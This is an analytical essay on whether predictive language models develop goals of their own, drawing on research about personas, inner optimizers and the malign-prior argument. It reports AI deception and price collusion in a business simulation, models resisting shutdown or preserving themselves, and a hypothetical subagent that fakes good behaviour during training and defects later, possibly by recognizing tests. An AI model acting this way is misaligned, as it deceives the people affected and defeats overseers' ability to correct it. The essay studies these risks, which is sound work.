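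Jacob Andreas (2022) describes this inference in *Language Models as Agent Models*. People write because they have beliefs and aims, so a text is evidence about both, and a network can lower its loss by estimating them. Andreas argues that language models sometimes form partial representations of an author's beliefs and aims that influence the text they generate. In a toy experiment, he trained a small network on statements by artificial authors who disagreed about which propositions were true. The network's outputs contradicted each other overall, but when it continued a text by one kind of author, it tended to stay consistent with that author's beliefs.

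A predictor has to model the characters in a story as well as its author. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

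A simulated person can still differ from a real one in a way that a single conversation doesn't reveal. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person in the answering role has to pick an object at the start and stick to it while answering yes-or-no questions about it. If a language model plays this role and the user asks at the end what the object was, the model names something that fits its earlier answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never picked one.

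A perfect predictor would also behave this way. Suppose the answers so far leave four equally likely objects. In a record of a human game, the player has already chosen one, but the choice isn't in the text, so the best forecast gives each object a probability of 1/4. Sampling from such forecasts produces whole games with the same frequencies as human games, although nobody chose an object. Rollouts from the two-coin mint likewise settle on one bias without anyone picking a coin.

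The test is therefore good evidence that no single player with a fixed choice is producing the text. It applies when only the visible conversation carries over from one reply to the next. If a model first writes its choice in hidden notes, the notes become part of the context, and its later answers can follow from them.

### When predicting is harder than acting

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a network trained on human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it. One of his examples uses a hash function, which turns a text into a code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Some web pages list such codes, each followed by the text that produced it.

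Suppose the text is eight random lower-case letters. The person who made the page only had to pick the letters and run a program to compute the code from them. A predictor sees the code before the letters. If it can't reverse the function, its loss is 4.7 bits per letter, or 37.6 bits in total. An ideal predictor would have almost no loss, because the code practically determines the letters. Similarly, a scientist can report results by writing down what happened, while a predictor has to forecast them from the description of the experiment.

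Yudkowsky's argument is about the best possible score, and a real network can fall short of that with little increase in its average loss if such pages are rare. The argument shows that log loss can reward abilities that no author has, but a character in a rollout would not automatically have those abilities. A network that could reverse hash functions would mostly use this ability to predict people who can't, and would write a successful codebreaker only where the context made one likely. The argument is also about ability, so it is no reason to expect preferences, and whether such a capable network would contain an inner optimizer is a separate question.

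### Conditioning on success

A predictor can produce goal-directed behaviour without preferring success if the context indicates that the goal was reached. For example, if a prompt introduces a text as the winning entry in a competition, the best forecast of that text depends on what winning entries are like.

Suppose that people in a large set of records face the same problem. In 90% of cases they take the usual action, which works 10% of the time. In the other 10% they take a rare action, which works 90% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each action a among the successes:

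P(a | success) = P(a) · P(success | a) / P(success)

The numerator is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the usual action and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the rare one, so each action has probability 0.5 given success. An agent that maximized its chance of success would always take the rare action.

We can condition again by sampling actions from this new distribution, keeping only the attempts that succeed, and training a second predictor on them. The rare action now has a probability of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Each round multiplies the odds of the better action by nine.

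| How the action is chosen | Probability of the better action | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| As in the records | 10% | 18% |
| Conditioned on success once | 50% | 50% |
| Conditioned twice | 90% | 82% |
| Conditioned three times | 98.8% | 89% |
| Maximizing the chance of success | 100% | 90% |

The result depends heavily on the prior. If only one person in a million took the better action, conditioning once would raise its probability to about nine in a million, and raising it above one half would take seven rounds. An action with zero probability under the prior stays at zero. A lightly conditioned predictor therefore stays close to what people usually do, and repeated conditioning moves it toward maximization over the actions the prior allows.

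A conditioned predictor can still do much better than the people or programs it learned from. Suppose walkers turn at random in a maze with ten junctions, each with two turnings. Only one walk in 1,024 reaches the exit, but a predictor trained on records of these walks and conditioned on reaching the exit will take every turn correctly. *Simulators* cites the Decision Transformer, a real system that works this way. It learned from random sequences of actions and matched the best methods for learning from recorded behaviour.

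### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

These calculations assume that an action works equally well whoever takes it. But an expert's action can reveal something the expert knows. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this misleads a predictor that starts to act. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, and a model learns to predict records of this. When the model reads a new record, it can correctly infer where the prize is from the expert's choice.

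Now suppose the model makes the choice without information about where the prize is. It samples a box at random, treats the choice as if an expert had made it, and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

The same thing happens if the expert is fallible. Suppose there are two doors and the expert opens the one with the prize 90% of the time. A model that picks a door at random then gives that door a 0.9 probability of having the prize, when the right probability is 0.5. Its excess loss was zero on the expert's records, but is 0.74 bits on the result of its own choice. If it picks again before seeing behind either door, it will repeat its first choice with probability 0.82. If it repeats the choice, it will give that door a probability of 0.988, although neither pick gave it any evidence about where the prize is.

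This is consistent with the chain rule, which guarantees that sampling from perfect forecasts reproduces the training distribution. When the model also writes what is behind the door, its rollouts describe experts, and the prize is behind the chosen door in 90% of them, as in the records. The forecast goes wrong only when the result comes from a real door.

The remedy is to learn from the results of one's own actions, but not from the fact that one took them. Let θ be the hidden fact, here the location of the prize, and let o be what the model observes after action a. Ordinary conditioning multiplies the prior by P(a | θ), the probability that an expert would take this action if θ were true, and by P(o | θ, a). For the model's own actions, the first factor has to go:

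P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) means that action a is an intervention from outside the process that produced the records. There is no observation before the door opens, so the probability stays at 0.5.

A model can act on this by drawing one possible value of the hidden fact θ from its current posterior, doing what an expert would do if that value were true, and then updating on the result alone. Ortega and colleagues note that this procedure, called Thompson sampling, converges to the expert's behaviour under broad conditions. Thompson sampling requires knowing which parts of the record are the model's own actions and how θ influenced the expert, and ordinary text doesn't come with this information.

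Training can teach a model to distinguish its own actions from observations. The training target for an observation is what came next, as in pretraining, and the target for an action is what an expert would have done in the same situation. The problem also shrinks when the model can observe most of what the expert knew, because the expert's choice then reveals little more.

Conditioning on success can cause a similar error, since choosing a goal is also an action. Suppose roads are icy on half of all nights. Drivers who can see the road drive fast when it is dry and always arrive on time. When it is icy, they drive slowly and arrive on time 80% of the time. Of the on-time trips, 56% were fast, so a model that can't see the road and conditions on arriving on time will drive fast 56% of the time. It has in effect assumed that the road is probably dry. But if fast driving always fails on ice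 and slow driving is as reliable on dry roads as on icy ones, driving fast works on only half of all nights, while driving slowly works on 80% of them. Conditioning more strongly on success makes the model drive fast even more often.

### Tools and feedback loops

A character who orders a dangerous chemical in a story does no harm, but if someone connects the rollout to a shop, the order goes through. Keshet's point that sampling is not choosing may affect whom we blame, but the chemical still arrives. *Simulators* acknowledges this objection, citing an essay in which the pseudonymous Veedrac argues that a model can produce the outputs of a deadly agent without caring about their consequences.

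Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which developers asked Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model, to run a business for maximum profit. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Competitors would have lost just as much whether the aim belonged to a character or to the network, but the difference affects what might prevent such behaviour. A different context or character may remove an aim that belongs to a character, while an aim that belongs to the network may persist whichever character is speaking.

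*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit et al., 2023) takes the objection further using the theory of active inference, in which an organism can reduce its prediction errors by changing either its predictions or the world. The paper argues that language models fit the theory except that they lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects. Kulveit and co-authors expect the loop to close as models act more and their outputs come back to them as data. A model might then acquire a drive to make the world match its predictions.

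A model's forecasts of its own words are right on average in every rollout, because the sampling program draws the words from those forecasts. If the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6, the program writes "tea" 60% of the time. But this alone doesn't push the model toward text that is easier to predict. If developers train the model with log loss on its own unselected rollouts, the average adjustment to the weights is zero, because the best forecast for tokens drawn from the model's forecast q is q itself. Chance can still make the text more uniform over many rounds, because a rare word that happens not to appear in one round loses probability in the next.

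If developers keep only the rollouts that achieved some goal and train the model on them, they condition it on success, and each round moves it closer to maximizing success at that goal. A drive to change the world is therefore much more plausible if training rewards the effects of outputs than if outputs are merely added to the training data.

### Prediction after post-training

Post-training often does reward results. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared how well Llama 2 and OLMo models predict text before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The post-trained versions were consistently worse, including on conversations with chat assistants. Training both versions further on the same kinds of text generally did not close the gap.

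Conditioning on success would have a similar effect. In the example with two actions, a predictor conditioned once has an excess loss of 0.53 bits on the original records. Conditioning a second time improves the policy but raises the excess loss to 2.54 bits, because the predictor then assigns a 90% probability to the rare action, which people take only 10% of the time.

Some preference training has the same mathematical form as conditioning. It rewards good responses but also penalizes the model for moving away from the base model's distribution p. If r(x) is the reward for response x and β is the strength of a KL penalty, the best distribution is proportional to

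p(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Suppose reinforcement learning rewards a model with the log of the probability of success and penalizes KL divergence from the base model with weight β. The optimal policy at β = 1 is the base model conditioned on success, and at β = 1/2 it is the base model conditioned on two independent successes. In this ideal case, the post-trained model is still a Bayesian conditional of the base model, although it no longer predicts ordinary text well. Real training may not reach this optimum, and not all reinforcement learning includes a KL penalty.

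Li and colleagues also found that the post-trained models had become very good at predicting their own text, where they gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On human text, they were about as uncertain as the base models, or slightly more so. The researchers also collected 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-word phrase appeared in 60% of a post-trained model's responses to a prompt. Several long phrases often recurred in the same order with varying text between them, like the headings of an outline.

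The researchers suggest that these phrases serve as a blueprint. An agent with a long plan needs to rely on its own later actions, so it benefits from a predictable future, whereas a good predictor of human text has to preserve the uncertainty in that text. The repeated phrases are good evidence that post-training narrowed the range of responses, but weaker evidence of planning, because training that rewards only a few kinds of response would also produce repetition.

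### The Assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think much of the simulator account still holds after post-training. In their *persona selection model*, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one, called the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain how the post-trained network behaves.

The persona account makes sense of a surprising finding called *emergent misalignment*. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code when users hadn't asked for it, and the model also began to express a desire to harm people. On this account, each training example is evidence about what kind of character would write it. Suppose a malicious character has a prior probability of 1% and would write insecure code half the time, while a competent and honest one would do so 1% of the time. One example of insecure code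 then raises the probability that the character is malicious to 34%.

If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, both characters are about equally likely to provide it, and the probability of malice stays at 1%. Researchers have found that adding such requests to the training prompts prevents the broader misalignment. GPT-4o's activations provide further evidence, because a pattern that strongly controls emergent misalignment also appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters.

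These results support the view that characters influence the Assistant's behaviour, but they don't show that characters explain all of it. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what else might influence it. On the *operating system* view, the network runs the simulation and has no aims of its own. On the *shoggoth* view, named after a fictional monster, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could stop doing so. On the *router* view, a simple learned mechanism selects which character to simulate, and its selections can serve a goal that no character has.

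They illustrate the router view with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about them only up to 2020. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer, so the system deceives the user although no character is lying.

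### Testing whether the simulator is neutral

If a network only simulates characters, the Assistant's preferences should not affect the network's forecasts of events outside the Assistant's control. Marks and colleagues tested this with a message in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. One task is a harmless probability problem, and the other is a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result of the flip, and the model has to continue the user's text.

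The post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 versions of the test, which varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, so a general bias towards heads doesn't explain it. The base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

Assigning 88% to one outcome of a fair coin and 1% to the other is a very bad forecast, with an expected loss of 3.4 bits, compared with 1 bit for a 50/50 forecast. It also violates consequence-invariance, which requires that swapping two equally probable futures only swap their forecasts. On this test, the base model was close to neutral between the outcomes, but the post-trained model was not.

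The bias is compatible with several accounts of where the preference is. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has come to share the Assistant's preferences. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters, including the simulated user. A third possibility is that the network is still predicting, but has learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like.

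Other evidence counts against the strongest version of the shoggoth view. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual chat format, it continued with the technical data of a programming notebook, much as a base model might. They say that outside conversations, post-trained models typically show no more sign of coherent goals than base models do. Another exception, besides the coin, is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the opening of instructions for making anthrax, even though the text contained no conversation with an assistant.

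### How far text prediction measures capability

If post-training only selected a character that the base model could already simulate, a model's log loss might be a good guide to what the finished assistant can do. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, argues for using it this way. The logarithm of perplexity is the average log loss. On OpenAI's main test data, code that the models had not trained on, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and 0.91 for GPT-4, which could reason usefully in writing. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

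Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that pretraining loss helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss of about 0.876 but scores only 137. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

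Some of this gain doesn't require a new source of agency. OpenAI points out that reasoning in writing before answering greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. A model can use the intermediate steps in a rollout to solve problems it can't solve in a single forecast, just as a person can do more with paper. Training a model to produce such rollouts could mean selecting a more careful character.

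Reinforcement learning can also create goal-directed behaviour where there is no character to select. Marks and colleagues mention networks that started from random weights and became superhuman at chess and Go without seeing any human games. They expect that much more post-training will give language models more chance to develop this kind of agency. However, they did not find that the persona account became less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

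## Whether an agent can arise inside an accurate predictor

Reinforcement learning can give a model goals because it rewards results. Pretraining doesn't reward results, so any goals a base model had of its own, apart from those of the characters it simulates, would have to arise as a by-product of learning to predict. A low loss only loosely limits how often such goals could affect the model's forecasts.

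### How much a low loss rules out

A predictor with a low average loss can still make gross errors if they are rare. If a network gives a probability of about one in a million to a token that the ideal predictor gives a probability of 1, its excess loss on that token is about 20 bits. If this happens in one context per million, it adds only 0.00002 bits per token to the network's average loss. A system that writes a billion tokens a day in contexts like those of its training text will make about a thousand of these errors daily.

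A network with zero excess loss makes no such errors in any context that its training distribution produces. Real networks have some excess loss, and the average doesn't show which contexts it comes from. Errors scattered at random would mostly do little damage. But something might select which errors occur, so that, for example, an estimate of harm is too low exactly when a dangerous decision depends on it.

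Training works against rare errors. A bad forecast on a training text produces a large loss, and the update reduces that loss even if it contributes little to the average. The errors most likely to survive are in contexts that training seldom or never includes. If training produced an inner optimizer with its own objective, that optimizer could select errors in those contexts. Such selection could also occur if the ideal posterior itself gave weight to hypotheses in which strategic agents produce the data.

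### Inner optimizers

An inner optimizer is a process that a network learns and uses to search for outputs that serve some objective. A network that predicts chess games might learn to search through possible moves because strong players do. This search would be harmless if the network used it only to improve its predictions.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a more worrying possibility in 2019, in a paper called *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, restate the argument for a network trained to imitate people:

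1. Part of the network is a subagent with a goal that extends beyond the current forecast.
2. The subagent believes that training will change its weights if the network predicts badly.
3. It therefore lets the network predict well during training, so that its goal survives.
4. When it believes that training is over, it chooses outputs that serve its goal.

During training, this network would give the same forecasts as an honest one, so both would have the same log loss. Even zero excess loss would not rule out a subagent that acts only in contexts the training distribution never produces. *Notes on Learning the Prior* attributes the risk to the kind of solution that is simple for networks. Some goals may have very short descriptions, and a network that pursues one of them could predict well merely as a means to it.

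Hubinger and colleagues claim only that this might happen, and their examples come from reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter report that Hubinger thinks the argument covers every kind of machine learning, but they argue that it fails for imitation because steps 2 and 3 are both implausible.

Against step 2, they point out that a subagent would exist only because it helps the network predict, and that it would do so within a single computation that ends with a forecast. The subagent could explain all its experience with a model in which its choices affect nothing outside that computation. A model in which its choices also affect future weights and events on Earth would be more complicated and explain no more. The subagent might know a lot about how engineers train networks, since this helps to predict text, but would have no reason to connect that knowledge with its own choices.

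This objection is convincing for a subagent that learns about its effects only from experience, but less so for a network trained on detailed descriptions of systems like itself. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when they are under evaluation, and possibly when they are in training. The evaluation study used reasoning models, which have been through post-training, so it doesn't show that pretraining alone leads a network to connect such descriptions to itself.

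Cohen and Hutter dispute step 3, arguing that training would gradually remove the subagent. To predict well, the network must contain a component that works out what a person would write. During training, the subagent only passes on that component's answer, which doesn't require an agent. Training should therefore repurpose the subagent's weights for something more useful. They compare this to a network that learns to identify both the subjects of images and the artists in audio recordings. If training continues with images alone, the network gradually loses its ability to identify the artists.

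They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture. It also depends on how the gradient affects unused weights. If the subagent always passes on the answer, small changes to some of its weights may not affect the forecast, so the gradient for those weights would be zero. They would fade only if something else acted on them, such as a penalty on large weights, or if training repurposed them.

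Cohen and Hutter also answer Yudkowsky's argument that a network able to simulate human planning must be able to plan. They accept that the network may contain a planning routine, but the routine works only with the goal and available actions it is given. Suppose the network predicts emails from someone who wants to build computers. The routine works out which emails would help that person, and the network uses the result to predict text. This process doesn't give the routine its own goal or send the emails.

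### Strategic agents in the ideal posterior

Even a network with no inner optimizer could mislead people if the posterior it approximates is misleading. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this possibility in 2016 for Solomonoff's universal mixture, which gives short programs more weight.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent life evolves in some of them. The inhabitants may work out that their universe is one of the programs in somebody's mixture, and that the mixture reads its forecasts from some feature of their world. If they care about what happens in other universes, they have a reason to make that feature match the real data for a long time, so that their program gains weight relative to less accurate ones. They could then make their program give a false forecast just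 before an important decision.

Xu estimates that specifying such a universe takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes. The lower end comes from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules. But Xu thinks specifying the observations that surround an important decision takes at least a million bytes, so any program that predicts them must be long anyway.

Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly and then lies need not be longer than one which only predicts correctly. The program contains the physics of a universe, and the inhabitants of that universe work out what lie to tell and when, which adds nothing to the program's length.

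Cohen and Hutter answer that there is always a shorter honest program. To match our data, the inhabitants would have to pick our world from some distribution of worlds worth influencing. A program that draws directly from the same distribution produces the same data, and it is shorter because it doesn't need to specify any inhabitants.

In the comments on Cohen's *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), Cohen and Christiano disagree about whether the inhabitants could control the forecasts. Cohen's example has 80 output instructions with three possible settings each, and the inhabitants can't observe any of them. Guessing them all correctly would take about 127 bits. Christiano replies that the inhabitants could influence many possible outputs at once, and that a program which reads data from a camera on Earth also needs a complicated output rule. They disagree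 about the difference in length between two programs that nobody can write down, and a difference of 20 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a million.

More data would settle part of the question. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that the universal mixture's forecasts eventually match those of any computable source, even with a terrible choice of universal computer. Strategic hypotheses cannot spoil the forecasts forever, because each false forecast reduces their weight. Suppose a strategic hypothesis has 90% of the weight and gives a chemical leak a probability of 0.1%, while an honest hypothesis has the other 10% and gives it 50%. The mixture's forecast is about 5%. If the leak happens, the strategic hypothesis drops to less than 2% of the weight, but too late to prevent the harm from the leak.

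The bound on the mixture's total loss has the same weakness. If the program for the true source has 10,000 bits, the bound allows about 500 errors of 20 bits each, at any time. Commenters on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) disagree about how reassuring the bound is, since a hypothesis with goals could save its errors for the moments that matter.

Data also can't distinguish between hypotheses that have made the same predictions so far. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, contrasts the hypothesis that all emeralds are green with the hypothesis that those found until 2020 are green and later ones are blue. Green emeralds found before 2020 support both equally, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities remains equal to the ratio of their priors. Finding green emeralds in 2021 refutes the second hypothesis, but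 not a version with a later date.

Wyeth once rejected Christiano's argument and now sees no obvious logical flaw in it, but still guesses that the universal mixture isn't malign in practice. The argument requires another universe that is simple, develops life fairly quickly, has a great deal of computing power, and contains a civilization that cares about influencing other universes. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds that nobody inside a program could calculate the universal mixture exactly, because it is uncomputable.

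Sterkenburg notes that researchers regularly use Solomonoff induction to help explain deep learning, but Christiano's argument doesn't carry over easily to trained networks. The universal mixture ignores how long a program runs, whereas a network has limited computation for each forecast and cannot simulate the evolution of life. Pretraining also targets the conditional distribution of text instead of a posterior over world models.

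Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on Solomonoff's mixture and requires only a predictor that reasons about its own situation. In its example, leaders ask an honest oracle whether people will later approve of going to war. The oracle suspects that it is in a simulation, so its answer may depend on what it thinks the simulators will do.

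One defence is to be cautious whenever plausible hypotheses disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and uses the remaining probability to ask a human demonstrator for help. For example, if one leading hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the imitator could use the lower probability for each action. It would then take the first action with probability 0.2, take the second with probability 0.1, and ask for help with probability 0.7. Its requests become rare as it learns. This protects against a strategic hypothesis only if an honest one is also among the leading hypotheses.

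### A bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, whatever the source of the danger. They choose a harmful event and imagine deploying a Predictor behind the guardrail that blocks risky answers. The Predictor counts as dangerous if this raises the log-odds of the event by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They then sort all possible Predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss and define two quantities:

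- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction, in any band and at any step.

The probability that a Predictor is dangerous at a given training step is the sum, over all bands, of the probability of being in the band times the probability of being dangerous given that band:

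P(dangerous) = Σ P(band) · P(dangerous | band) ≤ Σ P(band) · C_bad · R_shell = C_bad · R_shell

The inequality follows from the two definitions, and the last step uses the fact that the band probabilities sum to one. If R_shell is 10⁻¹² and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C_bad is 10¹² instead, the bound is 1, which any probability satisfies. Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice, so the result depends on their reasons for thinking both are small.

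They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to fail on 100 critical turns with each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If 1% of Predictors make each of these 10,000 errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make them all is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

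A more general, geometric version of the argument treats a Predictor's deviation from the ideal as a random direction in a space with about as many dimensions as there are questions. If there are 1,000 dimensions, and harm requires at least half of the deviation's squared length to lie in 10 particular ones, the paper's formula puts the probability of harm below 10⁻³⁵⁰.

Whether the errors are independent matters a great deal, because a single mechanism could produce all of them. A probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ corresponds to about 66,000 bits, as if each error had to be specified separately. A rule such as "underestimate the harm in conversations of this type" might take 100 bits, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 10⁻³⁰, and the same rule could produce ten errors or 10,000. An inner optimizer could be even more flexible, because it could work out which errors to make, as the inhabitants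 of Xu's simulated universes do.

A Predictor can make these errors without having a goal. One that gives every statement the same probability assigns the same risk to releasing an answer as to withholding it, so the guardrail never blocks anything. If the chatbot is harmful, this Predictor makes all 10,000 errors. Such Predictors may be common in bands with a high loss, and R_shell is the fraction in the worst band.

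Bengio and colleagues also prove a sharper bound that considers each band separately and weights it by the probability that training is in it. High-loss bands matter little for a well-trained Predictor, but a compact mechanism can survive in low-loss bands if it acts rarely enough. They therefore require training to include a minimum share of questions about harm. If such questions make up 1% of training and the Predictor is 5 bits off on a tenth of them, its average loss rises by 0.005 bits, which is probably enough to notice. If it is 5 bits off on only one in 100,000 of them, the increase is 0.0000005 bits.

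They reply that the harmful pattern remains rare among all patterns with the same loss, whether the errors come from an inner optimizer, ordinary inaccuracy or a hypothesis about a hidden agent. This is true if we count patterns of answers, but random weights don't make all patterns equally likely, because the same weights produce the answers to many questions. They also acknowledge that the argument can fail if harmful deviations lie in directions where the weights can vary widely without changing the loss. The argument that R_shell is small is therefore plausible for harms that require thousands of unrelated mistakes, but weak for harms that one simple rule could cause.

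Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because training is consequence-invariant, so it contains no signal favouring harmful Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident. Suppose that in some band, one random Predictor in a trillion contains a general-purpose planner, that 1% of those with planners are dangerous, and that no others are. The dangerous fraction is then 10⁻¹⁴. If planners help to predict people and training nearly always produces one, the fraction rises to about 1%, which makes C_bad about 10¹². Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for such accidents by checking whether quantities that affect training, such as gradients, can distinguish stand-ins for dangerous Predictors from other Predictors with the same loss.

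The bound also gives no protection against a misleading posterior, because it calculates risk from Pₙ, the posterior given the fixed dataset. If strategic hypotheses dominated Pₙ and made a dangerous plan look safe, a Predictor that copied Pₙ perfectly would still count as safe. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior that really models a malicious agent would assign a high probability to the harm the agent causes, so the guardrail would block more answers. That reply works if the hypothesis describes an agent who will cause harm in our world, but not for Christiano's hypotheses, whose purpose is to give reassuring forecasts.

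### Whether imitating people is safe

Cohen and Hutter argue more directly that imitation is safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be imitating people very poorly. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, and so away from this behaviour.

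Critics object that nobody has ever had such power, so the training data don't show what a person would do with it, and some people would surely abuse it. This objection doesn't affect the claim that seizing control would be unlike anything people have done. But it matters if people hand power to the imitator voluntarily, because its data don't cover that situation. The argument also relies on close imitation in the situations that matter. Low average loss doesn't guarantee this, because a single catastrophic departure from human behaviour would hardly affect the average.

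David Krueger suggested in 2019 that an imitator might learn to pursue goals optimally, because "achieve this goal" is a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a human would". Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all its data, and that even very careful human work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure it succeeds.

Cohen and Hutter also consider a model that believes it is writing a story about an AI takeover, a scenario from a 2022 story by Gwern. They reply that human writers can describe a takeover but can't supply a plan that would work, so a model imitating them wouldn't either. This reply is weaker if the prompt calls for a writer with unusual abilities. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out that a predictor can produce work beyond anyone in its training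 data by predicting people who might exist under some condition. They see this as an advantage over pure imitation, but it also takes the system further from the human behaviour that Cohen and Hutter's argument relies on.

Cohen and Hutter don't extend their argument to reinforcement learning. With Bengio and Stuart Russell, they showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) that a KL penalty for departing from a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy does not reliably control an advanced agent. One reason is that the penalty for unlikely behaviour can be small. If the predictor gives some course of action a probability of one in a million, making it certain adds about 20 bits of KL divergence, or 0.02 bits per token over a text of 1,000 tokens. Sampling from the predictor would almost never produce this behaviour, but an agent could choose it if the reward outweighed the penalty.

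### Evidence of goals in trained networks

Much of the evidence of goals in language models comes from systems that developers trained further after pretraining. Bengio and colleagues cite tests in which models behaved deceptively or tried to preserve themselves, and others in which some frontier models resisted shutdown when they had unfinished tasks. Post-training could have produced this behaviour by rewarding results or by selecting a character that acts this way, so the behaviour isn't evidence that pretraining creates an inner optimizer.

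The results for networks trained only to predict are less alarming. The base model in Marks and colleagues' coin-flip test was close to neutral between the outcomes. Wu and colleagues measured preparation for later tokens, and Othello-GPT keeps a record of the board, but neither finding shows that a network prefers some outcomes to others.

A base model can still write about a character who wants to avoid being switched off. To show that this goal belongs to the network, researchers would need to find that it affects predictions even when no character has it or when the characters want the opposite. The coin test checks for such an effect with one kind of preference.

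Such tests can reveal a goal, but passing them is poor evidence that a network has none. To be 95% confident that a network departs from the ideal in fewer than one context per million, researchers would have to check about three million random contexts and find no departures. Even then, the result would apply only to contexts like those they sampled, and an inner optimizer that recognized tests could pass them all. Researchers can look for a goal in a network's activations without triggering the behaviour, but they have to know what a goal would look like there, and a search for one kind of planning could miss another.
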